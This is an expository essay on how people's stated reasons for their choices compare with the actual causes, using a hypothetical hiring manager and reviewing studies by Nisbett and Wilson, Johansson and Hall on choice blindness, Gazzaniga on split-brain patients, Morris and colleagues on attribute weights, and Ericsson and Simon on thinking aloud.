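Courts rely on what agents say, both in remarks made before anyone sued and in the employer's explanation, which has a formal role at the second step. The legal scholar Sandra Sperino objects in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* that courts give these stated reasons significant weight without full proof. But the method also lets the plaintiff test those reasons. Once the company says it rejected Green for blocking its roads, he can look for white employees who did something comparable and kept their jobs.

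### Motives in made-up stories

Psychologists have also tried to measure lasting motives, such as a need to achieve or to have influence over people. In the picture-story method, a person writes a short story about each of several ambiguous pictures, perhaps of two people in a laboratory. Trained scorers then count certain themes. A character who wants to do something better than anyone has done it before adds to the writer's score for achievement, and one who tries to impress or control others adds to the score for power. Psychologists first worked out which themes to count by arousing a motive in some people and comparing their stories with other people's. For instance, they might tell people that a test measured their intelligence.

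Questionnaires ask people directly how much they care about achievement. In *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?*, McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger (1989) argued that questionnaires and stories measure different things. They called the motives that appear in stories implicit and those that people claim on questionnaires self-attributed. In their view, implicit motives develop early in life, before a child has much language, and come from the pleasure of certain activities. Implicit motives predict what people do over years when nobody is directing them, such as how far they rise in management. Self-attributed motives come from what people later learn to value in themselves, and predict what they choose when a situation makes clear what others expect. So a manager might sincerely call himself ambitious and apply for every promotion his boss mentions, yet do little to improve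 his work when left alone.

If this is right, people's scores on the questionnaire and on the stories should hardly agree. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-Analytic Evidence of Low Convergence*, combined studies that had used both methods and found an average correlation of only about 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone who scores above average on the questionnaire therefore has about a 54% chance of scoring above average on the stories, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

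But two measures can also disagree because one of them is unreliable. In *To Dispel Fantasies About Fantasy-Based Measures of Achievement Motivation*, Doris Entwisle (1972) objected that a person's score on one picture poorly predicts his score on the next. She put the reliability of achievement scores at 0.3 to 0.4, far lower than psychologists usually accept. John Atkinson, who had helped develop the method, answered that motives weaken temporarily after people express them, as hunger does after a meal. Someone who writes about striving in one story may therefore write about something else in the next, and his total score can still be informative. David Winter and Abigail Stewart (1977) found a simpler reason why scores change when people retake the test. Many people assume they should write something new, and their scores are more stable if the researcher tells them not to worry about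 repeating themselves.

Atkinson's answer shows that a measure with inconsistent scores can still be valid, but a useless measure would give inconsistent scores too, so evidence that the totals predict behavior is more persuasive. Unreliability also can't explain all of the disagreement between the stories and the questionnaires. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If these were 0.35 for the stories and, say, 0.8 for the questionnaires, the corrected correlation would be 0.13 / √(0.35 × 0.8), or about 0.25, which is still low.

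This method relies entirely on people's words, but not on their beliefs about themselves, because they are writing about two strangers in a laboratory. The colleague can't use it to learn why the manager turned down this applicant. At most, if his stories were full of people defending their position, she would have slightly more reason to think he saw an experienced rival as a threat. She would still have to find out whether he saw this applicant that way.

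### Reconstructing the agent's thinking

Historians usually want the motive for one particular act, and the people who could tell them are often dead. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Idea of History* (1946) that historians find motives by re-enacting the agent's thoughts. To learn why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a historian works out from the evidence how Caesar saw his situation, then thinks through for himself what Caesar was trying to do about it. Collingwood held that a historian who has understood this already knows why Caesar crossed and doesn't need to look for a general law.

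Carl Hempel argued in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) that historians, like physicists, explain an event by showing that it was to be expected under general laws, even if they leave the laws unstated because they are familiar or hard to formulate. He thought that imagining oneself in another person's place may suggest an explanation, but doesn't confirm one and isn't necessary. A historian who can't imagine being a paranoid ruler may still use abnormal psychology to explain what the ruler did.

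William Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) defended a position close to Collingwood's. One of his examples is Louis XIV's decision in 1688 to take military pressure off Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. According to the historian G. M. Trevelyan, Louis calculated that the invasion would tie William down in a long civil war while France dealt with its other enemies. The decision was a disastrous mistake, but it makes sense once we see that it was the reasonable thing to do given what Louis believed. Dray argued that any law strict enough to cover the decision would have to include so much detail about Louis that it would apply to nobody else. He thought historians rely instead on a principle about what it is reasonable to do in such a situation, and a king who did otherwise would not refute it.

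Hempel later replied that this shows only that the decision was reasonable from Louis's point of view. To explain why Louis made it, he argued, we must add that Louis was disposed to act reasonably in such matters, which is an empirical claim about how he generally behaved. Hempel was right that Dray's account leaves something out, but adding this disposition doesn't solve Davidson's problem. If a reasonable king had two good reasons to withdraw his troops, knowing that he was reasonable wouldn't show which one he acted on.

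Historians deal with this by checking details, such as what the person knew when he acted. If Louis had ordered the withdrawal before he knew that William might sail, he could not have done it to let William get stuck in England. The colleague can check the manager's motive the same way. If the computer log shows that he moved the application to the rejected folder without opening the page that lists the applicant's jobs, her work history can't have been his reason.

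Reconstruction is risky because people can nearly always find reasoning that would make an action sensible. Historians may credit a ruler with a strategy when he was only angry, or assume he shared their idea of what was reasonable. They also tend to overlook causes that the agent never considered, such as the late hour.

Historians rely heavily on letters, diaries and memoirs, but they need not believe them. Collingwood illustrated this with a murder story in which a young woman confesses to a killing she did not commit. The detective doesn't believe her, but he asks why she would confess and concludes that she is shielding somebody. Similarly, if the manager told the applicant that she lacked experience but told the personnel department that he had withdrawn the post, a colleague who believed neither explanation could still learn something from the fact that he gave both.

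## Do people's stated reasons match the known causes of their choices?

The manager's colleague can't check his explanation against the real cause of the rejection, because she doesn't know what it was. Psychologists can avoid this problem by introducing a cause themselves, much as researchers could vary the age on made-up applications. They can then ask people why they chose as they did and see whether anyone mentions that cause.

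Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and added several of their own. Psychologists had long distrusted introspection. The school that relied on it alone had collapsed by the 1920s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*. But social scientists still asked people why they had married, moved house or chosen a detergent, and generally believed the answers. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and that they explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it.

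### Causes that people left out

In one study, 81 psychology students memorized a list of word pairs. The researchers had chosen eight of the pairs to each bring a target word to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them still remembered nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

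It is hard to show that any one of these students is wrong about why he chose his word. Out of 100 students who learned the pair, about 20 would give the target word, but about 10 of them would have given it anyway. So if a student says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it, there is a roughly even chance that the pair did not influence him. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made this kind of objection in a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson. The same problem arises with the made-up applications, because a difference between two groups doesn't show which of their members were influenced.

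The objection doesn't make the students' explanations accurate as a group. If the pair had brought the word to mind for about half of those who gave it, about half should have mentioned the pair, but hardly anyone did. Their answers were more accurate when the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, and about a third said that they probably had. But these reports didn't match the pairs' effects on particular words. For some target words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pair had probably influenced.

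The best-known study came about by accident, when Nisbett and Wilson tried without success to manipulate the smell of some garments on display and noticed an effect of position instead. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. The interviewers then asked whether position might have mattered, and virtually everyone said no, many with a look that suggested one of them must be confused. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the garment on the right.

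Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered room and told people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another, and most got stuck. He then wandered around the room and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, people tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

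Maier immediately asked them how they had got the idea. Some said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Even they may not have remembered its effect, because people also credited a hint that didn't work. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord helped nobody, but when he gave some people this hint before the helpful one, all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

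People can also mistake an effect for its cause. Some students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent was warm and enthusiastic, and others watched one in which the same man was rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent hardly differed between the interviews, but most of the first group liked them and most of the second group found them irritating. So the students' opinion of the man had affected their opinion of these traits. Yet those who had seen the cold version said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

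The manager would make this mistake if the applicant's age put him off, he thought less of her work history as a result, and he then said that her work history had put him off. His colleague couldn't detect the mistake by asking whether he really thought poorly of her work history, because he could truthfully say yes.

### Influences that were not there

People also report influences that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read the whole passage, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. They rated its emotional impact on a seven-point scale, and leaving out a description changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a point. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description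 had increased the impact.

An average can conceal effects that cancel out. But if the crib made the story more moving for 86% of readers, the others would have had to find it less moving by about six times as much, on average, for the averages to match, which is hard to believe. Readers were more divided about the description of the baby, so some of its effects may have canceled out. The drowning may also have moved most readers so much that their ratings were already near the top of the scale, leaving little room for a messy crib to raise them.

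In another study, 90 students watched a short documentary. Some watched it while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and others watched it out of focus. Neither distraction detectably affected their ratings of the film. Of those who had heard the saw, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% of those who had watched the blurred film said the blur had done so. Nisbett and Wilson called the reports about the blur the only reasonably accurate ones in their demonstrations.

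Some of these answers may have been polite rather than sincere. An experimenter who apologizes for the noise and asks whether it affected someone's rating is practically suggesting that it did. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants in these studies might have said what they thought the experimenter wanted, and that people in the stocking study might have denied an effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981) went further in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, arguing that the data did not hold up once such pressures were taken into account. The objection is strongest where the researchers suggested a cause and people agreed, and weaker for the word pairs, since nobody would be embarrassed to say that "ocean" made them think of "Tide".

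Nisbett and Wilson also said that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They added that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and that many of the things they expected to make no difference did. This makes it less likely that they had selected situations that would favor their conclusion, but they were still looking for influences that people would miss and had no reason to test the obvious ones.

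### Guessing what usually causes what

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's mistakes followed a pattern. In their view, someone explaining his own response judges how plausible it is that one thing would cause another, much as he would when explaining somebody else's. This is an inferential theory of self-knowledge, but it emphasizes shared theories rather than evidence about the particular case. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light, and some are assumptions people pick up from their culture, such as that flowers please people. Others come from experience or from a resemblance between the supposed cause and the response.

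Suppose someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that he had asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked only that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer may well be true, because shared theories about why people enjoy things are often right. Such theories also explain why Maier's participants credited the wrong hint, since a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a cord that happens to be moving.

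If people explain themselves in this way, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should be able to give the same explanations. Earlier work on emergencies suggested that observers can. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, yet participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who had only read about the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference.

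Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed a fuller test, the closest of these studies to the manager's case. Women read a long file on a female applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, mentioned a serious car accident, and said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her. The readers judged how likable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she was, and then said how each of the five factors had affected each judgment. Observers who had seen no file guessed how the same factors would affect their own judgments.

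Nisbett and Bellows worked out each factor's actual effect by comparing readers whose files differed. The table gives the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson reported. A negative correlation means factors with higher reported effects tended to have lower actual effects.

| Judgment | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
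| **Intelligence** | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| **Liking** | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| **Sympathy** | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| **Flexibility** | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers accurately reported what affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers were accurate too, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. For the other judgments, the readers' reports matched the observers' guesses much more closely than they matched the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of inside knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

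That standard is sensible, but these figures are weaker evidence than they look, because with five factors each correlation compares only five pairs of averages. If we treat the five factors as a sample of those the researchers might have tested, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the readers' reports about sympathy could have had almost any relation to the truth.

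Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They objected to the original statistical tests and complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. But a reader could give a fairly accurate report without any such access. If she noticed that she liked the applicant a great deal and remembered that the file called the applicant attractive, she might infer that looks were part of the reason.

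Agreement between readers and observers doesn't show that they reached their answers in the same way. A man may know that he put on a coat because he felt cold, and his neighbor may correctly guess this from a thermometer. Adair and Spinner therefore thought that such comparisons could not isolate what the person himself had access to. Other psychologists tried to improve the test, without much success. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote the psychologist Peter White's 1987 conclusion that the original claim was untestable at the time and that tests of a simpler version had been inconclusive. They thought the field lacked a clear case of an ungrounded explanation to compare with ordinary ones.

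### Reasons for choices people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to ask people for their reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter sometimes slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, so that the participants picked up the face they had rejected.

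After the researchers dropped two participants who had seen how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed only 46 of them, or 13%, at the time. Including swaps that people claimed afterwards to have noticed, even if they had also wrongly picked out other photographs, brought the total to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness". Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs.

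The participants readily explained choices they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the face in front of them had. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he preferred dark hair, which can't have been why he chose her. Other explanations fitted only the face the participant had chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was holding. Many were too general to tie to either face. Raters who didn't know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participants had not made.

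For the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. They analyzed the language of 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of swapped ones, counting hesitations, laughter, expressions of doubt, verb tenses and signs that linguists associate with lying, among many other things. They found only two differences, both in explanations that people had drawn out to about a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in these explanations when the choice was real and 7.8% when it was swapped. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%, respectively.

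Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither remains statistically significant after the standard correction for making more than 30 comparisons. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. But their word counts showed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so the method could detect some kinds of difference.

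People may make up their reasons for real choices too, but Johansson and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis that needed more testing. Another possibility is that people answer by looking at the photograph and saying what they find attractive about the face. If they really chose it a few seconds earlier, what attracts them now is probably what attracted them then. If the experimenter has swapped the photographs, the same method gives a wrong answer, and the wording may not reveal the mistake. On Moran's transparency account, people find their reasons in roughly this way, which works only when the agent is looking at the right thing.

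On either explanation, the colleague should pay little attention to how confidently or vividly the manager speaks. If people sound just as sure about choices they never made, then sounding sure is no evidence that someone's stated reasons are the real ones. She might do better to ask him more patiently, since guided interviews seem to help people notice the swaps.

In a comment published with the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people care little which of two strangers is more attractive. They also suggested that some participants had suspected a swap but been reluctant to say so. Johansson and colleagues replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were astonished to learn of the trick, and that most had been sure they would notice a swap. They had also moved the experiment to a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas,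 chose one, and then unknowingly sampled the other while explaining their choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

Moore and Haggard had asked for a test with moral decisions. Lars Hall and Petter Johansson later altered people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and many respondents argued for the opposite of what they had marked. But marking a questionnaire takes only a moment, and a manager who had spent a week choosing between two finalists for a job would surely notice if the wrong one were hired.

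Choice blindness may arise partly because people identify their choices by what they did, and not only by what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also make the opposite mistake, rejecting an outcome they wanted with great confidence when they had reached it through an incorrect action.

### The chicken and the shovel

A striking explanation of this kind came from a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. Each half of the brain receives what a person sees on the opposite side, and in most people the left half controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, who described the case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978), briefly showed the patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He then chose related pictures from a set in front of him. His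 right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.

The shovel went with the snow. But when the researchers asked the patient why he had chosen these pictures, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. On the usual interpretation, the left half of his brain had not seen the snow, but it could see which pictures his hands had chosen and supplied an explanation that fitted both.

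Gazzaniga came to think that the left half of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter" that explains the person's behavior to himself. The case shows that a person can fluently explain his action without access to what guided his hand, and without any sense that he is guessing. It doesn't show how often people do this when both halves of the brain can exchange information. Even this patient explained his choice of the chicken correctly, in the same answer.

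A more recent paper, *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017), by Yair Pinto and his colleagues, reported on two patients who could say where things had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, or point to them with either hand, but could not compare things on the left with things on the right. Gazzaniga and others replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from the other, for instance from small movements. Whoever is right, we can't assume that the speaking half of such a patient's brain gets no information about what the other half has seen. If the first patient had some faint impression of snow, his remark about the chicken shed was not pure invention, though it still left out the most important fact.

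### Were people wrong about their reasons?

Some critics think the researchers in the stocking study asked people for their reasons, then judged the answers as if they had asked for causes. The philosopher Constantine Sandis argued in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015) that psychologists who study confabulation often confuse the considerations on which people act with other things that move them. He thought people are often right about the considerations but have little idea why those considerations struck them as reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about the stocking case in the journal *Philosophy*, similarly argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding, which is the proper object of introspection, with the psychological causes of that process.

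Suppose a shopper said she chose the right-most pair of stockings because it had a finer knit. The knit was the same in every pair, so her claim about the knit was false, but it might still have been her reason. Perhaps she examined the pairs from left to right, the last one seemed finer, and she chose it for that reason. In that case she acted on a false belief, as Othello did, and the pair's position helped cause that belief. Or perhaps she settled on the last pair and thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked, in which case the knit was never her reason.

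We can't tell from the study which of these happened, so it doesn't show that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. The researchers might have learned more by asking some shoppers to describe each pair before choosing. If those shoppers had described the right-most knit as finer, the first explanation would be more likely. Johansson and colleagues regretted that the task was so artificial, and thought that a choice between products of different quality would have been better.

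Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that psychologists have generally exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions because they have tested people's awareness badly. To test it well, researchers have to ask about the information people really used, and ask soon enough. Newell and Shanks thought that position probably mattered in the stocking study only because it affected the order in which people looked. Someone who compares each pair with the next, and prefers the later one if it seems at least as good, is judging by quality and may be right to say so. A question about position would seem irrelevant to her. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people were shopping around and holding off on choosing the garments they saw first.

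This is a good defense of "I chose it for its quality", but not of "its position made no difference". If the researchers had moved the stockings around, many shoppers would have chosen a different pair. So position was a cause, even if it worked through the order in which people looked, and almost everyone denied it.

The distinction between reasons and causes defends some participants' answers better than others. Maier's participants knew they were tying a weight to the cord to make it swing within reach, but they didn't know where the idea had come from, which was what Maier had asked. The students who said "Tide" had not needed a reason for thinking of that word first. But the students who blamed the teacher's accent for their dislike of him were answering a question about causes, and they reversed cause and effect.

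Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed for much of what these critics wanted to defend. They granted that a person knows what he was paying attention to, what he feels and plans, and whether he was pursuing a particular intention, often better than any observer does. They also said that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about the processes behind their choices. Their evidence counts against people's claims about what influenced them, but it gives little reason to doubt what people say their aims were.

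The experiments still show that sincere people often overlook an influence they would not have expected, and sometimes deny it when asked directly. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, or that people never know by introspection what moved them. Even this limited finding is serious for the manager's colleague, because he could be right about his reason and still be sincerely wrong that the applicant's age had no influence.

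She could adapt the test that Nisbett and Bellows used by describing the vacancy and the applicant to a few managers who had never seen the file, and asking them to guess why he had turned her down. If they all guessed "experience" and he gave the same reason, she would learn little from his answer that she could not have guessed. If he gave a reason that none of them had thought of, he might be drawing on something only he knew. But an unusual answer can still leave out the real cause. Nobody would have guessed that the professor would mention monkeys, yet he left out the swinging cord.

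## When do people report their reasons accurately?

Nisbett and Wilson looked for mistakes in people's accounts of their reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied a more ordinary kind of choice, in which people compare several features of each option, as they do when renting a home or picking a movie. Participants knew a good deal about how they had chosen, and more than observers who had seen all their choices.

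### Working out people's weights from their choices

In the first two studies, each participant chose 100 times between two imaginary homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, which changed with each choice. In a third study, people chose between real movies, described by ratings of features such as plot and dialogue, and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to report it.

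The researchers then used the choices to work out how much each feature had mattered. In the standard model, a person gives each feature a weight, multiplies the weight by how well a home does on that feature, and adds up the results:

value of a home = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen) + …

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and the homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet. A 2,000-square-foot home then scores 0.5 for size, and a 1,600-square-foot home scores 0.3. If the larger home has the worst kitchen (0) and the smaller one has the best (1), the larger home scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 overall and the smaller one scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.425. This person should therefore choose the smaller home if the two are otherwise alike.

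People often take shortcuts, though. They may look only at the feature they care about most, treat all the features they care about as equally important, or notice which home is better on each feature without considering by how much. In the example, someone who looked only at size would choose the larger home. So would someone who kept the original weights but ignored how large the differences were, because size outweighs the kitchen by 0.75 to 0.20. Someone who treated the two features as equally important would choose the smaller home.

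Counting combinations of these shortcuts, the researchers had six possible methods to tell apart. A single choice can't distinguish them, because several methods can lead to the same home, but they produce different patterns over 100 choices. The researchers looked for the method and weights that best fitted each person's choices. They tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew, and it identified both correctly. Only 40% of the real participants used the standard model. Earlier psychologists had assumed that everybody did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

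A weight found this way describes a cause. If traffic has a large weight, changing the traffic would have changed many of the person's choices. The method therefore resembles a counterfactual test repeated many times on one person.

After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said how well each one described what they had done. The researchers had calculated nine weights for each person, and they compared these with the nine the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

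People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then recruited observers, showed each of them all the choices one earlier participant had made, and asked how that person had chosen. They paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy. The observers' reported weights correlated with the true ones at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the participants' 0.80 and 0.57. The participants therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard for inside knowledge. They also identified their method of choosing more accurately than the observers did, but by a smaller margin.

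These results would have surprised most specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and actual weights. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. However, the scientists were almost exactly right about how many people would identify their own method.

Individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. No measured trait, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, reliably predicted who would do well. So the colleague has little reason to trust the manager more because he prides himself on his self-knowledge.

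### Accurate weights and unknown motives

The participants may have been more accurate than the observers without remembering anything about how they chose. Someone asked how much he had cared about traffic could consider how much he cares about it now, as Moran's transparency account would suggest. He would usually be right, because how much people care about traffic rarely changes within an hour. Carruthers could add that participants had their own inner speech to interpret, which the observers never heard.

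Morris and colleagues looked for signs that people were relying on what they already knew about themselves. If they were, people with more experience of choosing homes or movies might give more accurate reports, and observers might do better when they resembled the person they were judging. The researchers found neither pattern. This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because someone may know that he hates noisy streets without having rented many homes, and a person of the same age and sex may not mind them at all. As a better test, the researchers suggest using a subtle visual cue to change how much weight people give to different features, then seeing whether they report the change.

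The result of this test would matter to the colleague because, if people report the weight they usually give each factor, the manager may describe his general policy well and still miss whatever was unusual about this decision, such as the late hour.

The task also made accurate reports easier than they would be in an office. The tables named every feature that was supposed to matter, and the questions afterwards listed the same features, so participants didn't have to think of any themselves. A job application doesn't list influences such as an employment gap looking worse because the applicant is 58. People also have little reason to hide that they like a large kitchen, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that in choices about other people, participants might not want to know about their biases or to admit them.

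Even knowing exactly how much weight someone gave a consideration wouldn't reveal their motive. Two people could give size the same weight, one because she is expecting a child and the other because he wants to impress his friends. If the manager correctly reported that age counted heavily against applicants, his colleague still wouldn't know whether he expected older people to retire soon or disliked working with them. The studies therefore support trusting people about which considerations affected their choices, and how much, at least when the considerations are explicit and harmless. Researchers have since used the same design on language models.

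### Thinking aloud

Three years after Nisbett and Wilson's review, Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of when such reports should be accurate. They assumed that whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time, and that he can report these items directly. Some of them pass into long-term memory, where he may or may not find them later. If he never attended to something, it is in neither place. When asked about it, he has to work out an answer, and may not realize he is doing so.

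This is why thoughts that people voice during a task are better evidence than their later answers to "why". A manager who thinks aloud only has to say what is already in his mind, such as "eight months in the last job" or "short letter". If the colleague asks for his reasons a month later, he has to remember those thoughts and also say how they were connected to his decision, which he may never have considered. If the colleague instead asks how he generally sifts applications, he may not recall any particular file and may just describe how a sensible manager would do it.

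The wording of the question matters too. If she asks "Did you look at her work history?", he could say yes without remembering anything. If she asks what he remembers about reading the file and he describes a gap between two jobs, his answer is harder to explain unless he did look.

Asking people for reasons changes how they think more than asking them to think aloud does. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked silently. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith (1962) gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between pegs, and told some of them to state a reason for every move. These people found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. Asking for reasons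 is therefore a good way to teach the puzzle, but the reasons people give don't show how they would normally solve it.

What people say just before they act can match what they do very closely. In a card-sorting experiment, participants stated the rule they were following before they placed each card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But the rules were simple, and participants had to put them into words, which the manager may never do with his standards.

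Ericsson and Simon thought that their theory could also explain some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. Most of Maier's participants never mentioned the swinging cord, but everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did. Those who solved the problem all at once may have attended to the cord too briefly to remember it. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people do know some things, such as their plans, and Ericsson and Simon pointed out that these are what one would expect to find in short-term memory.

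Practice makes reports less complete. As people get used to a task, they stop noticing the intermediate steps, so they can't report them. A manager who has read thousands of applications may see at a glance that one is weak, while someone new to the job has to read it line by line. The newcomer may therefore explain a rejection more accurately, even if the experienced manager makes better decisions.

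Ericsson and Simon report that people who think aloud generally don't mention their motives or reasons unless someone asks. The colleague might hear "eight months… short letter… no" and still have to infer what the manager wanted. The manager might also keep "58" to himself if he knew his colleague was listening. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a think-aloud record is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it omits. So if the manager says "58" while reading the file, that is good evidence that he noticed the age, but if he doesn't, that is weak evidence that it had no effect.

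### Going back to the moment of choice

If nobody recorded the manager's thoughts, a careful interviewer might still help him recover some of them. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the method Johansson and Hall had used to study choice blindness. Thirty students each made 15 choices between photographs of faces, and in three of those choices the experimenter swapped the photographs. After two of the swaps, he told the student to look at the photograph and say why they had chosen it.

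After the other swap, he left the photograph face down and interviewed them first, for between 17 and 45 minutes. He asked them to go back to the moment when they heard the question and saw the faces, and describe what happened next. If they started to justify the choice or talk about their taste in general, he brought them back to that moment. He asked "how" and never "why". For example, if someone said she had looked at the eyes, he might ask whether she had seen only the eyes or the whole face.

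Participants detected the swap in 20 of 25 cases (80%) after an interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. (Elsewhere the paper counts 24 and 46 cases.) These totals include people who only said they had noticed something when the researchers questioned them at the end or told them about the trick. Participants detected the swap on seeing the photograph in 8 of the 25 cases with an interview (32%) and 5 of the 48 without (10%). If interviews made no difference, a gap this unlikely would appear about one time in twenty, even treating each person's choices as independent.

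The later detections are less convincing, because anyone asked which photographs might have been swapped could easily have suspected the one that had led to a half-hour interview. The interviewer also knew which photographs he had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues replied that they wanted to keep to the original procedure and that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. But a transcript wouldn't show whether his manner made people suspicious. Using an interviewer who didn't know about the swaps would have removed this doubt.

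Also, to notice a swap, people have to remember which face they chose, and they could do that without knowing why they chose it. The interviewer repeatedly asked them to picture the faces, which may only have helped them remember what the faces looked like. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people who remember the moment this well are probably describing their choice accurately too. They suggest checking some of these descriptions by recording eye movements. If someone says she looked at the left-hand face first, a recording would show whether she did, but not whether she chose a face because of its smile.

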